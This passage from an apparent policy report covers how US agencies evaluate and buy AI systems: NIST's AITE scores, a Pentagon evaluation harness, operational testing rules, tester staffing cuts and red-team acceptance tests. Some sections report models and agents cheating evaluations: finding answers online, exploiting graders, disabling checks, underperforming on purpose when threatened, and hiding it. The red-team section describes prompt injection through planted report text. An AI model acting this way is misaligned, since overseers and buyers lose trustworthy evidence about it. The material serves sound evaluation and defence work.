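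Many emergency services would reverse those weights and penalize misses more than false alarms, which can reverse the ranking. Under the original weights, where a lower score is better, a cautious model that misses 30 percent of emergencies and raises no false alarms scores 0.30. An alert model that misses 5 percent and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of quiet clips scores 19.85. If a miss counted 20 times as much as a false alarm, the multiplier on the false-alarm rate would be 4.95, and the alert model would win with a score of 0.10 against 0.30. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) weights the two error rates equally, so even one laboratory uses different weights for different jobs. A vendor that could set the weights after the test could often determine which model wins.

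### What the first AITE scores show

By mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for a single unnamed example model. In the genome test, the model had to decide whether a set of genetic variants matched an image. Its average error rate was 56 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 55 to 57, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The test used 10,000 images, enough for NIST to be sure that the model did worse than guessing on this set, which NIST had deliberately filled with difficult regions of the genome.

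The public safety score looks much better, at 0.069 with an interval from 0.031 to 0.104. If it uses the formula above, which the specification calls the final metric, the model raised no false alarms, since one among 3,000 clips would have added 0.66. But zero false alarms on at most 3,000 clips only limits the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 1,000, and a rate that high would add about 2 to the score (1,980 × 0.001). The model could therefore still be worse than having no model.

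The published interval does not reflect this uncertainty because NIST calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which redraws samples at random from the results already collected. If those results contain no false alarms, the redrawn samples won't either. To show that false alarms add less than 0.1 to the score, NIST would need about 59,000 quiet clips without a false alarm. A contracting officer who saw only the score and its interval would not know this, so the agency needs a statistician when it writes the test as well as when it reads the results.

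The example's two specifications, dated May 28 and 29, also came after the model, which NIST lists as submitted on May 1. That order hardly matters for a demonstration, but a buyer should publish the rule before any model is submitted.

An agency cannot rely on AITE alone to evaluate a vendor's model. NIST plans to accept very few models and tests in the first phase, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). It tests models in order of arrival but chooses datasets by how easy they would be to add and their likely impact. It protects submissions as controlled unclassified information, so agencies cannot submit classified cases. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a page of answers for participants, also warns against expecting a model to do as well on new data and tasks, and says that NIST's reports are not endorsements. The program could still be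 useful to an agency that has an unclassified version of its problem. If NIST accepted the data, the agency would learn how several leading models perform on it without running the tests itself.

Written guidance on testing has similar limits. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance in January 2026, covers choosing, running and reporting automated tests but cautions that they cannot meet every objective. The July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, does not cover how to interpret results, so buyers still have to decide how confident to be in a system that passes.

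### MYSTIC DEPOT

Defense and intelligence agencies would like to run such tests routinely on their own networks. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose ways to do this under a project called MYSTIC DEPOT. Analysts had been complaining about inadequate testing. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the lack of proper evaluation and benchmarking the core problem in the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI.

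The first of the request's two parts is an evaluation harness, software that tests every vendor's model on the same tasks and scores it the same way. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, the harness would need an interface to the model, an engine to run the tests, a scoring system, a reporting layer, and continuous monitoring that automatically takes in and tests new models. It would have to work on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on machines with no outside connection. It would also simulate failing networks, run automated attacks, and let experts compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together.

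The second part is a method for writing government benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work. Contractors would identify the abilities a mission needs, break them into measurable tasks, write the inputs and scoring criteria, and check that the scores are meaningful. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* adds that openly available models would supply the baselines. This is sensible because an agency can run the same open model on any of its networks and keep an unchanged copy for years. But an open-model baseline doesn't measure how well the agency's own analysts do the job.

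The solicitation also requires "gaming resistance", meaning a vendor should not be able to raise its score without improving at the job. Testers can achieve this by keeping the questions secret, replacing them regularly, and limiting how many times a vendor may run the test and how much detail it gets back. A vendor told only whether it passed gains much less from each attempt than one that sees a score for every question.

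DIU wants to use the harness across many programs, which makes it more important that the tests be hard to game. Shared tests let agencies compare results and save each from building its own. But one leak affects every program at once, and a model that passes at the Army and again at an intelligence agency may have passed the same compromised test twice. Each program could reduce this risk by adding some test cases of its own.

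Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, reports that the government also wants the system to give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". This is hard because a harness that treats every model identically favors the models that suit it. The harness could report two scores for each model, one with the standard setup and one with a setup the vendor supplied before the freeze.

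Responses were due by March 24. DIU appears not to have announced an award by early December 2026, though it may have made one privately. Under DIU's general terms, such a notice can lead to an other transaction agreement for a prototype. The winner could then move to production without another competition, so the agencies should test the harness itself before one company's design becomes the standard. They could run it on a few systems with known faults and check whether the scores reveal them.

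### Contamination and answers found during the test

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Researchers can measure it by writing new questions that match an old public set in style and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) did this with about 1,200 problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. Contamination is therefore not a reason to dismiss every good public score, but an extra 8 points would lift a system that is right 85 percent of the time over a pass mark of 92 percent. Newer models have been trained on two more years of web text, which can include public test questions.

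An agent, a model that can use tools and take several steps by itself, can also find the answers during the test. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the test logs of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for such cases. (By October 2026, FedScoop called the center CAISSI in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).) On a set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 found published solutions online three times and the older model o3 did so once. CAISI had also mistakenly left one answer in a configuration file, and agents found it.

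A model can exploit the scoring software even when the test questions are secret. In one test, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to make a server hang. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the scoring software counted that as a success. Out of 498 programming tasks, CAISI found five that o4-mini passed without fixing the real problem, for instance by switching off a check. That error of about 1 percent barely affects an average score, but it means the test cannot show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

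More recent models still try to cheat. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it has tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Testers therefore need the full logs. CAISI had too many logs to read by hand. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that it had other models search them, using a list of known tricks for each test. People then checked the successful cases, though the search may have missed some.

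Cutting off the internet during the test removes the easiest way to cheat, but it can make the system look worse than it would be in use. If analysts will have a search tool, the tester can let the system search a saved collection of documents that predate the test cases.

### Setups that understate ability

Poor instructions or tools can make a capable model fail. In 2024 Meta published tests in which models had to find weaknesses in software, and the best result on one group of problems was 5 percent. In *Project Naptime*, Glazunov and Brand (2024), two Google security researchers, gave models a debugger, a way to run code, room to reason and several attempts, and the best score on the same group rose to 100 percent.

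This still happens with the newest models. GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC games depended heavily on the harness, and a buyer who used only the weaker harness could have falsely rejected the model. For a purchase, the relevant setup is the one that users will have. The vendor should be allowed to tune that setup on practice cases before the freeze, within fixed limits on time and computing. Otherwise, a failure may only show that the government wrote poor instructions.

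AITE's genome score is hard to interpret. An error rate reliably above 50 percent could mean that the model misreads the images, or that something in the wording pushes it toward the wrong answer. The tester could find out which by repeating a sample of the questions in several wordings. The tester should choose those wordings in advance and report all the results, because picking the best of ten prompts afterward overstates the model's accuracy.

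### Models that recognize a test

Some models can tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for the researchers' human baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind today's best models, so its score is better read as a floor than as a current estimate.

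A model that recognizes a test distorts the result only if it then behaves differently. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on multiplication problems and gave it access to a document. The model got 99 percent right when the document gave it a reason to do well, and 34 percent right when the document warned that models scoring above 50 percent would have their arithmetic ability removed. Because the researchers planted the warning, the experiment shows that a model can underperform on purpose but doesn't measure how often models do so in ordinary tests.

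Whether a model can recognize a test affects claims of ability and claims of safety differently. Recognizing a test doesn't enable a model to translate a language it otherwise couldn't, so a high score on private questions is good evidence of ability as long as the model did not cheat. A low score is weaker evidence of inability. On safety tests, good results deserve suspicion, because a model may follow the rules only when it detects signs of a test.

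Volkswagen's diesel cars had the same fault. Their software detected the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust during the test, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found this by measuring the exhaust while driving. A buyer can check an AI system in a similar way by slipping test cases into the ordinary work queue, in the same format and at the same pace as real ones, and comparing the system's behavior there with its behavior in the formal test. The buyer needs logs from daily use to do this, and a vendor that hosts the model may not provide them unless the contract requires it.

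## Operational testing with real users and missions

A triage system that finds 95 percent of the essential reports in a day's batch may not help the desk that uses it. Suppose the analysts find 90 percent on their own. If they read only the reports that the system flags, and mistakenly discard 5 percent of the essential ones, the desk finds 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, the same as before. With the same benchmark score, the desk could find more than 99 percent if the analysts keep reading everything and use the system as a check, but this saves no time.

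An operational test measures how well analysts and the system perform together. Typical analysts use the system for their normal work, with real reports and on their own network, while someone plays the opponent. Testers compare the results with those of analysts who work without the system.

### Effectiveness, suitability and survivability

Pentagon testers reach separate verdicts on a system's operational effectiveness, suitability and survivability, and on lethality if it is a weapon. Operational effectiveness is how well a unit accomplishes its mission when its own people use the system in the conditions they expect to face. Suitability is whether they can keep using it, which depends on reliability, training, ease of use, upkeep and how well it works with their other equipment. Survivability is whether the system and its users can avoid or withstand an attack and still do the mission.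 For office software, the relevant attacks are mostly cyberattacks.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general rules for operational testing. Testers must use a version of the system that represents what the troops will get, with trained operators, including the people who defend its network. The test conditions must include environmental extremes and the threats the department expects during the program's life. A vendor's demonstration rarely includes any of this.

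Critical operational issues organize the test. These are the questions about the mission that the test has to answer, and testers attach measurements to each. For the triage system, they might be:

| Critical operational issue | Verdict it informs | What testers would record |
|---|---|---|
| Does the desk warn officials of an attack in time for them to act? | Effectiveness | Hours from a report's arrival to the warning, and warnings missed, with and without the system |
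| Can ordinary analysts run the system through a month of shifts? | Suitability | Crashes, calls to the vendor, training hours, time lost to false alarms |
| Does the desk keep working during a cyberattack or after the link fails? | Survivability | Warnings missed during the outage, and time taken to notice and recover |

The wording matters. "Does the model classify reports accurately?" would turn the exercise back into a benchmark.

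### What published tests have found

Published operational tests of modern AI models are scarce, so the best examples come from other complicated software. One is MHS GENESIS, the military's electronic health record, which the Pentagon bought in 2015 under a $4.3 billion contract. It was adapted from a commercial product that civilian hospitals already used.

In late 2017 the Joint Interoperability Test Command, which tests shared military information systems, evaluated MHS GENESIS, the Defense Department's electronic health record system, at three of the first hospitals and clinics to receive it. Staff completed 56 percent of the 197 clinical and administrative tasks they attempted. In April 2018 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, concluded that the system was neither operationally effective nor operationally suitable. It found the system unsuitable because of poor usability,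 training and help-desk support, and recommended delaying further installations until the program fixed the problems.

The department did not resume installation until September 2019. After a further test in 2020, DOT&E found the system effective for basic work in ordinary clinics, though not in some specialties, and still considered the training inadequate. Installation finished in 2024. The earlier test delayed a useful product, but it also stopped the Pentagon from giving every military hospital a version that its first users could not work with.

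The Army's test of a Microsoft headset in 2022 shows why a comparison group is important. The Integrated Visual Augmentation System displays maps, night vision and other information in front of a soldier's eyes. In one live-fire event, soldiers hit fewer targets and fired at them more slowly with the headset than with their existing equipment, a result that a test of the headset alone could have missed. Many had headaches, eyestrain or nausea, and more than 80 percent of those who felt discomfort felt it within three hours. Congress then refused the $400 million the Army wanted for 6,900 headsets and provided $40 million to develop a better version.

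The best-known field result for military AI comes from exercises. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven had matched the efficiency of one that needed some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. But the two cells operated two decades apart, and much besides Maven had changed. An operational test would give similar cells the same targets in the same week, with and without the software, and would measure both speed and the number of wrong targets.

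### DoD Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adapts the general instruction to AI. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it would suit a program that finds vehicles in drone video. It does not apply to generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The department intended to add both when it had mature procedures for testing them.

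The manual therefore does not cover the systems most likely to come with a claim of general intelligence. The general instruction has no such exclusion and also covers services, so being generative AI does not exempt a system from operational testing. But testers have no official procedure written for generative AI. Most of the steps below would still make sense for a chatbot.

Both documents took effect on December 9, 2024. A year later GAO still treated the general instruction as current policy. In March 2026 DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) promised to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a replacement for the AI manual, so it is probably still in force, but a program office should check before citing it in a contract. The Barrier Removal Board can waive any part of the manual that is not required by law.

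A program forms a test team that includes AI specialists and helps set the requirements and the contract terms. The team matches the amount of testing to the risk. Its written strategy covers the measurements, the known limits of the model and its data, the evaluation of people and machine together, and the results to recheck after fielding. Testers also help the program manager negotiate access to the training data, the trained model and the developer's computing environment, though a company selling a leading commercial model would probably resist much of that.

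Developers train the model on one set of data and tune it on another. They share a third set with the testers so that both can measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves. This independent set cannot contain any item from the other three. It should include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs, and it should grow over time.

Testers then have to judge whether the independent set is good enough. The manual suggests measuring how much the set differs from the training data and how closely it resembles the conditions where the system will be used. A set can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, computer-generated snowstorms might differ greatly from the training images but still look nothing like the Arctic.

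Testers assess the users and the system together. They record accuracy, response time, workload and how often the system does something nobody asked for. They also examine whether users can predict what it will do, and whether they notice when it goes wrong and recover. For the triage system, testers could insert a few known errors into its output and count how many the analysts catch.

Such trials need more users than a buyer might expect. Suppose 12 analysts each work some shifts with the system and some without, in varied order, and the system saves them an average of 40 minutes a shift. If the saving varies among analysts with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about 2 minutes to 78. With 48 analysts and the same results, it runs from about 23 to 57. More shifts for the same 12 analysts would help less, because much of the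 variation is between analysts.

Testers also need surveys, which DOT&E notes are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration. But surveys can't replace timing tasks, since people may like a tool that slows them down.

**Live and simulated events.** Under the manual, testers combine live testing with virtual simulation, in which real people operate simulated equipment, and constructive simulation, in which the people are simulated as well. Simulation is useful for conditions that are rare or too dangerous to stage. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that officials at the Army's test command said digital models of their vehicle ranges let them run far more repetitions than a physical range allows and change the weather at will.

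A simulation can share the product's mistaken assumptions, particularly if the vendor built both, so testers have to compare some of the simulation's predictions with live results. They also have to test the model on the hardware that will run it, because engineers often compress a model to fit a small computer on a drone, and the compressed version may perform worse. Separate tests cover deliberate attacks on the model and its data.

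Testers document unexpected behavior and explain how the evidence supports their verdict across the full range of conditions. DOT&E also writes its own report on programs on its oversight list. The law requires a major weapons program to complete an operational test but not to do well on it, so a buyer still needs an acceptance test to refuse a bad system.

### Retesting after updates

The manual requires a program manager to set criteria before fielding for when the system needs another operational test. Testers help detect drift in the incoming data, and the program tracks which model version produced each result. Testers also support ways of returning to an earlier version if the new one performs badly. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the program can return to an earlier version only as long as the vendor keeps it running.

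The manual leaves each program to decide how large a change should trigger a retest. A quick first check is to run the old and new models on the same stored cases. Suppose that, on 400 cases, the new model gets 8 right that the old one got wrong, and 24 wrong that the old one got right. Its accuracy is then 4 percentage points lower. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur less than one time in 100. The comparison needs no analysts and could take an afternoon, but the agency must keep the stored cases away from the vendor.

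An accuracy test would miss changes in how people use the system. A new model might choose the same reports but write longer explanations, which analysts spend an hour a day reading. It might also sound more confident, so analysts check its work less. A change to the model's style or the screen layout therefore calls for a short trial with users, even if accuracy has not changed.

### Britain and the intelligence agencies

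Britain's closest counterpart to the manual is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers a system's whole life, from planning and data to use and maintenance, but focuses more on responsibility than on test procedure. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams assess ethical as well as technical risks, and the most serious risks go to senior officials or ministers.

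A British project team therefore knows who has to accept a risk, but gets less detail than an American team about withheld test data or simulation. Britain also has no equivalent of DOT&E, which must by law report to Congress on operational tests. The British armed services run trials through their own units, with help from the government's defense laboratory.

American intelligence agencies mostly test their own systems. The Pentagon's instruction applies to all its agencies and to highly restricted programs, so it formally covers the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the NSA. The CIA is outside the Pentagon, so DOT&E has no authority over it, and no office with comparable powers publicly reviews the CIA's tests. The president's June 2026 memorandum ordered the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to produce testing methods, which could make the agencies' tests more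 alike but would not make the testers independent.

In June 2024 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a pilot of the agency's own accreditation scheme, which uses a standard framework to evaluate AI models that analyze imagery and other geographic information. With accreditation, a second agency could avoid repeating basic tests, and could have learned about a product like Montgomery's. But NGA was also managing Maven when it announced the pilot, so it risked judging its own purchases. In March 2026 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered oversight of Maven moved from NGA to CDAO, which should reduce that conflict of interest. A model accredited for one kind of sensor and terrain still needs a trial with the analysts who will use it elsewhere.

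### Testing capacity since May 2025

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within a week. Military Times, reporting on a GAO review, puts the projected saving at $300 million a year. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, only 106 of the 126 posts were filled, and Hegseth said he was removing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". The number of posts had risen to 45 by September.

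GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more programs to cover, sometimes in unfamiliar fields. A halt to one support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO reported that the land warfare group had 5 posts in January 2026, down from 19, while the cyber group had almost recovered, with 9 of its original 10.

DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even so, the number of programs per authorized civilian post rose from about two to nearly four.

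DOT&E oversight is thinnest in the middle-tier pathway, where an AI prototype is likely to be. The oversight list includes 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, or about 14 percent, although Military Times reports that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this coverage. Staff told GAO that the services could use the pathway to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. The service test agencies can still test programs that DOT&E does not oversee. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify a weapon that had.

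Outsiders will find it harder to check test results because the Pentagon removed DOT&E's annual reports from public view in 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a Defense Department access card, and that an official cited the danger that adversaries could use AI to compile American weaknesses from the reports. That danger is real because the reports describe faults in hundreds of systems. But a letter published by the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026) notes that the law requires an unclassified version for Congress. POGO, a watchdog group, has posted copies of the reports, so a buyer can still study the older tests.

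The CDAO office that promotes responsible AI is also short of staff. It is supposed to build trust in AI through testing and monitoring, but as of February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorized posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). By then, the department had counted 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The council through which the services share advice on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), and officials in four parts of the department told GAO that they could have used the council's help then.

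The shortage could affect retesting in particular. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). A program that doesn't monitor its system is unlikely to notice when the system needs another test. These ten cases cannot represent all 378, however.

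### The dispute over speed

Hegseth regards slow testing as dangerous. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes his January 2026 strategy, which describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks". In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

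Delay can lead to deaths. In 2007 American troops in Iraq were dying in vehicles that could not withstand roadside bombs. The Pentagon rushed heavily armored trucks, known as MRAPs, into service by building, testing and delivering them at the same time, and thousands had reached Iraq by mid-2008. Ordinary weapons programs are far slower. In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major programs were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first capability, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019.

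AI models can also become obsolete during testing. If a test takes 60 days and the report another 30, a vendor that updates its model every month will have replaced the tested version three times by the time the report is finished. During those months, soldiers would have had either an older model or no model at all.

The opposing argument is that testing gets the blame for problems it only reveals. GAO compares testing to the "canary in the coal mine". Programs start with optimistic promises, testers find that the system falls short, and fixing it takes time and money. In November 2025, the Pentagon and the Navy complained that a draft of GAO's report had unfairly cited testing as a cause of delay, and GAO clarified that the delays had a combination of causes. That month, Hegseth ordered the department to reduce test oversight.

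When a program skips a test, users find the faults that the test would have caught. POGO gives the example of the M16 rifle, which went to troops without adequate testing and failed in combat. Hegseth's trade works only if the equipment that arrives sooner also works, because equipment that fails in combat turns acquisition risk into operational risk.

Kane and Chaudhry take a position between the two. They think the department was right to remove barriers and should have done so earlier, but has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it now buys. They warn that operators will learn not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and will work around it. They also note that the department missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, even though it had created a board to waive test requirements months earlier.

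Neither side has published an estimate of how many days operational testing adds to an AI purchase. Without one, the MRAP case is the better guide to when haste makes sense. People were dying in the existing vehicles, and the Pentagon relied on proven technology for the new trucks. Engineers already understood how armor and a V-shaped hull deflect a blast, so the claim made for the trucks was ordinary. A claim of general intelligence is neither proven nor well understood, so a buyer in a hurry has more reason to test it than the Pentagon had to test the trucks.

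### Early and repeated testing

In a December 2025 report, GAO recommended four practices it had seen at successful companies that save time without dropping tests: involve testers from the start, test in repeated short cycles, use digital copies of the product, and collect users' opinions throughout. Pentagon policy already included some of these practices for software programs and urgent purchases, but mostly not for major weapons or the middle tier, where most of the money goes.

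Involving testers late wastes time. Officials from nearly half the programs that GAO reviewed said they had not consulted testers while writing their acquisition strategies. Air Force testers sometimes needed an extra year to negotiate with a contractor for data and models that the program had not secured in the contract. The testers had also usually waited for a signed report before telling a program what they had found, so developers could spend weeks building on a known fault.

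GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which called for written agreements on how users would give feedback during testing, because it thought its existing policy was enough.

The evidence for the approach is suggestive. GAO compared policies and the documents of eight programs with commercial practice, but it did not measure whether defense programs that worked this way finished sooner or delivered better systems. The companies it studied also wanted to find faults in their own products, whereas a vendor selling to the government may want to hide them.

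The method suits AI software, which testers can copy and rerun far more cheaply than an aircraft. An agency with its cases ready could run the triage system on old reports in the first week. For the next two weeks, a few analysts could use it in shadow mode, in which it processes live reports but nobody acts on its output. One desk could then begin using it, with a second analyst checking what it discards, while a larger comparison continued. The system would be in limited use within Hegseth's 30 days, and a useless one would probably have failed in the first week. When the vendor updated the model, the agency could rerun the old reports, and much of what it had learned about training, screen layout and the network would still apply.

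DOT&E now wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. With closer cooperation, testers who have spent a year helping to improve a product may be reluctant to fail it, and the vendor will have learned how the testers think. An agency can limit both problems by having one group of testers work with the vendor from the start and a second group judge the product on cases the vendor has never seen.

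## Red-team tests as a condition of acceptance

If an agency has one group of testers help the vendor and another judge the finished product, it should divide its red teams the same way. A red team attacks a system, or tries to make it misbehave, on behalf of the system's owner or buyer. Most AI red teams look for faults so that the developer can fix them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often in collaboration with the developer. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes that definition and traces the company's use of outside red teams to 2022. A team that finds 50 faults has done well under that definition, but the contracting officer still doesn't know whether to pay for the system.

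A red team that is only looking for faults can follow hunches and stop when the money runs out. But if its report decides whether the vendor gets paid, the vendor and the buyer both have reasons to dispute or distort it. The vendor can object that the attackers had access no enemy would have, or that they counted harmless odd behavior as a breach. A buyer with a deadline can give the team two days and treat the lack of findings as a pass. The two sides therefore need to agree on rules before the test.

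According to ExecutiveGov, DoD Instruction 8585.01 already lets the Pentagon's cyber red teams, which attack its networks, serve as acquisition testers, assess the vulnerability of systems in use, or play the enemy in exercises.

### Five rules to agree on in advance

The triage system reads reports from outside the agency, so an adversary could plant text in them that the system mistakes for an instruction. Researchers call this agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. A contract that makes resistance to this attack a condition of acceptance should first describe the attacker, for example a foreign intelligence service that can get text into public sources but cannot enter the agency's network. Without that description, the red team might trick an administrator into giving up a password, a tactic real spies use but one that reveals little about the product.

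The contract then sets how much time and access the attackers get, such as six people for 20 working days, with the user manual but not the model's weights. Access can matter more than time. In trials of formally verified aircraft software, for instance, the red team started with a foothold inside the aircraft's computer.

The contract should define a successful attack in terms that an observer can check. For the triage system, an attack might succeed if it keeps an essential report from ever reaching the analysts, but a strange reply would not count. Because a model can respond differently each time, the contract should also state how often an attack has to work. Once is enough for a leak of classified text, but an attack that only reorders the queue might have to work in three of ten fresh runs.

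The stopping rule should require the red team to use its whole budget, whatever it finds. A buyer who can choose when to stop could fail almost any vendor by extending the test until something breaks, or pass almost any vendor by ending it early.

Finally, the contract attaches a consequence to each level of severity. These are illustrative:

| Severity | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Planted text makes the system send classified material off the network | The buyer rejects the system |
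| Serious | Planted text hides an essential report, and the analysts do not notice | The buyer withholds payment until the vendor fixes the fault and a fresh team fails to reproduce it |
| Moderate | Planted text pushes irrelevant reports up the queue, and the analysts notice within a shift | The buyer accepts the system for limited use at a lower price |
| Minor | The system's summary is oddly worded but accurate | The buyer records the fault and pays in full |

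Someone who works for neither the vendor nor the red team should assign the levels, because red teams tend to overrate their own findings.

If the agency rejected every model that had been successfully attacked, it would have nothing to buy. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. But the number of successful attacks varied sharply among the models, and more capable models were not always more secure. A buyer can therefore use such results to choose among vendors.

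### Cooperative and adversarial assessments

Pentagon cyber testers have long worked in two phases. DOT&E (2014) describes the first, a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, as an open examination meant to identify all significant weaknesses. Testers read documents, inspect equipment, interview staff, run automated scans and try passwords. In the second phase, the adversarial assessment, a red team attacks as a particular enemy would, while users try to carry out their mission and defenders try to detect the attack and recover. The first phase can also substitute for the enemy's reconnaissance, so the red team need not spend months learning what a patient adversary would learn. The *Cyber Handbook* (2025) of OPTEVFOR, the Navy's operational test force, still lists both phases.

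The pattern suits AI with some changes. In the cooperative phase, the vendor would hand over the system's instructions, filters and known weaknesses. The testers would list every point where outside text or images enter the system, and try attacks that have worked on other models. The vendor would then repair the system and freeze it. In the adversarial phase, a new team would attack it during ordinary shifts, without telling the analysts when.

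*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook problems that arise from interactions among models, users and their surroundings. Testing during real work also corrects this. A planted report that fools the model does little damage if the analyst spots it, and the red team has to include analysts in the test to find out whether they do.

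Repairs are harder to check in a model than in ordinary software, where an engineer can often find the faulty line of code and show that the correction removes the vulnerability. If a vendor retrains a model to resist one planted message, a reworded version may still succeed. The second team should therefore try variations on each repaired attack as well as the original.

Pentagon policy requires less than this. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, points out that neither the Defense Department's AI test manual nor the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 makes red-teaming a formal phase of testing a model. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, warns that the department could field systems that do their jobs well but fail under deliberate attack, and proposes a mandatory security test in every AI program. The manual does require the department's testers, in survivability tests, to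 try to corrupt a model's data, disguise inputs so that the model misreads them, and extract information from it. But it excludes generative AI and does not specify any result that should make the buyer reject a system.

An authorization to operate is not a substitute for a red-team test. Standard (2021), in slides on the Pentagon's cyber testing, noted that contracts for developmental testing had come to focus on obtaining one of these authorizations.

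Qualified attackers are also scarce. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), cyber red teams usually lack expertise in attacking machine learning, while machine learning specialists may lack the skills of a hostile state's hackers. The paper proposes that the government combine the two groups and start with voluntary exercises at one or two large AI companies. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) says that no defense organization had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams. Until one does, the contract has to state what experience the attackers need.

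### The crowdsourced pilots

In the Pentagon's best-known AI red-team exercises, testers looked for faults but had no power to reject anything. From January 29 to February 27, 2024, CDAO's first "bias bounty" invited the public to look for unknown risks in chatbots, beginning with open-source ones. The software firms ConductorAI and Bugcrowd ran it, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024).

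A later pilot examined two possible uses in military medicine, summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency and the armed services. They compared three popular language models and reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to the official release reprinted in OrangeSlices' *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise, which CDAO declared a success in January 2025.

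Clinicians were a good choice because they can recognize a dangerous omission in a patient's summary that a hacker would miss. The published total is 800 findings, but CDAO does not appear to have published which of the three models was safest, how many findings were duplicates, how many could have hurt a patient, or how many conversations the testing covered. The number of conversations matters because 800 findings in 2,000 would be alarming, while 800 in 200,000 might be tolerable.

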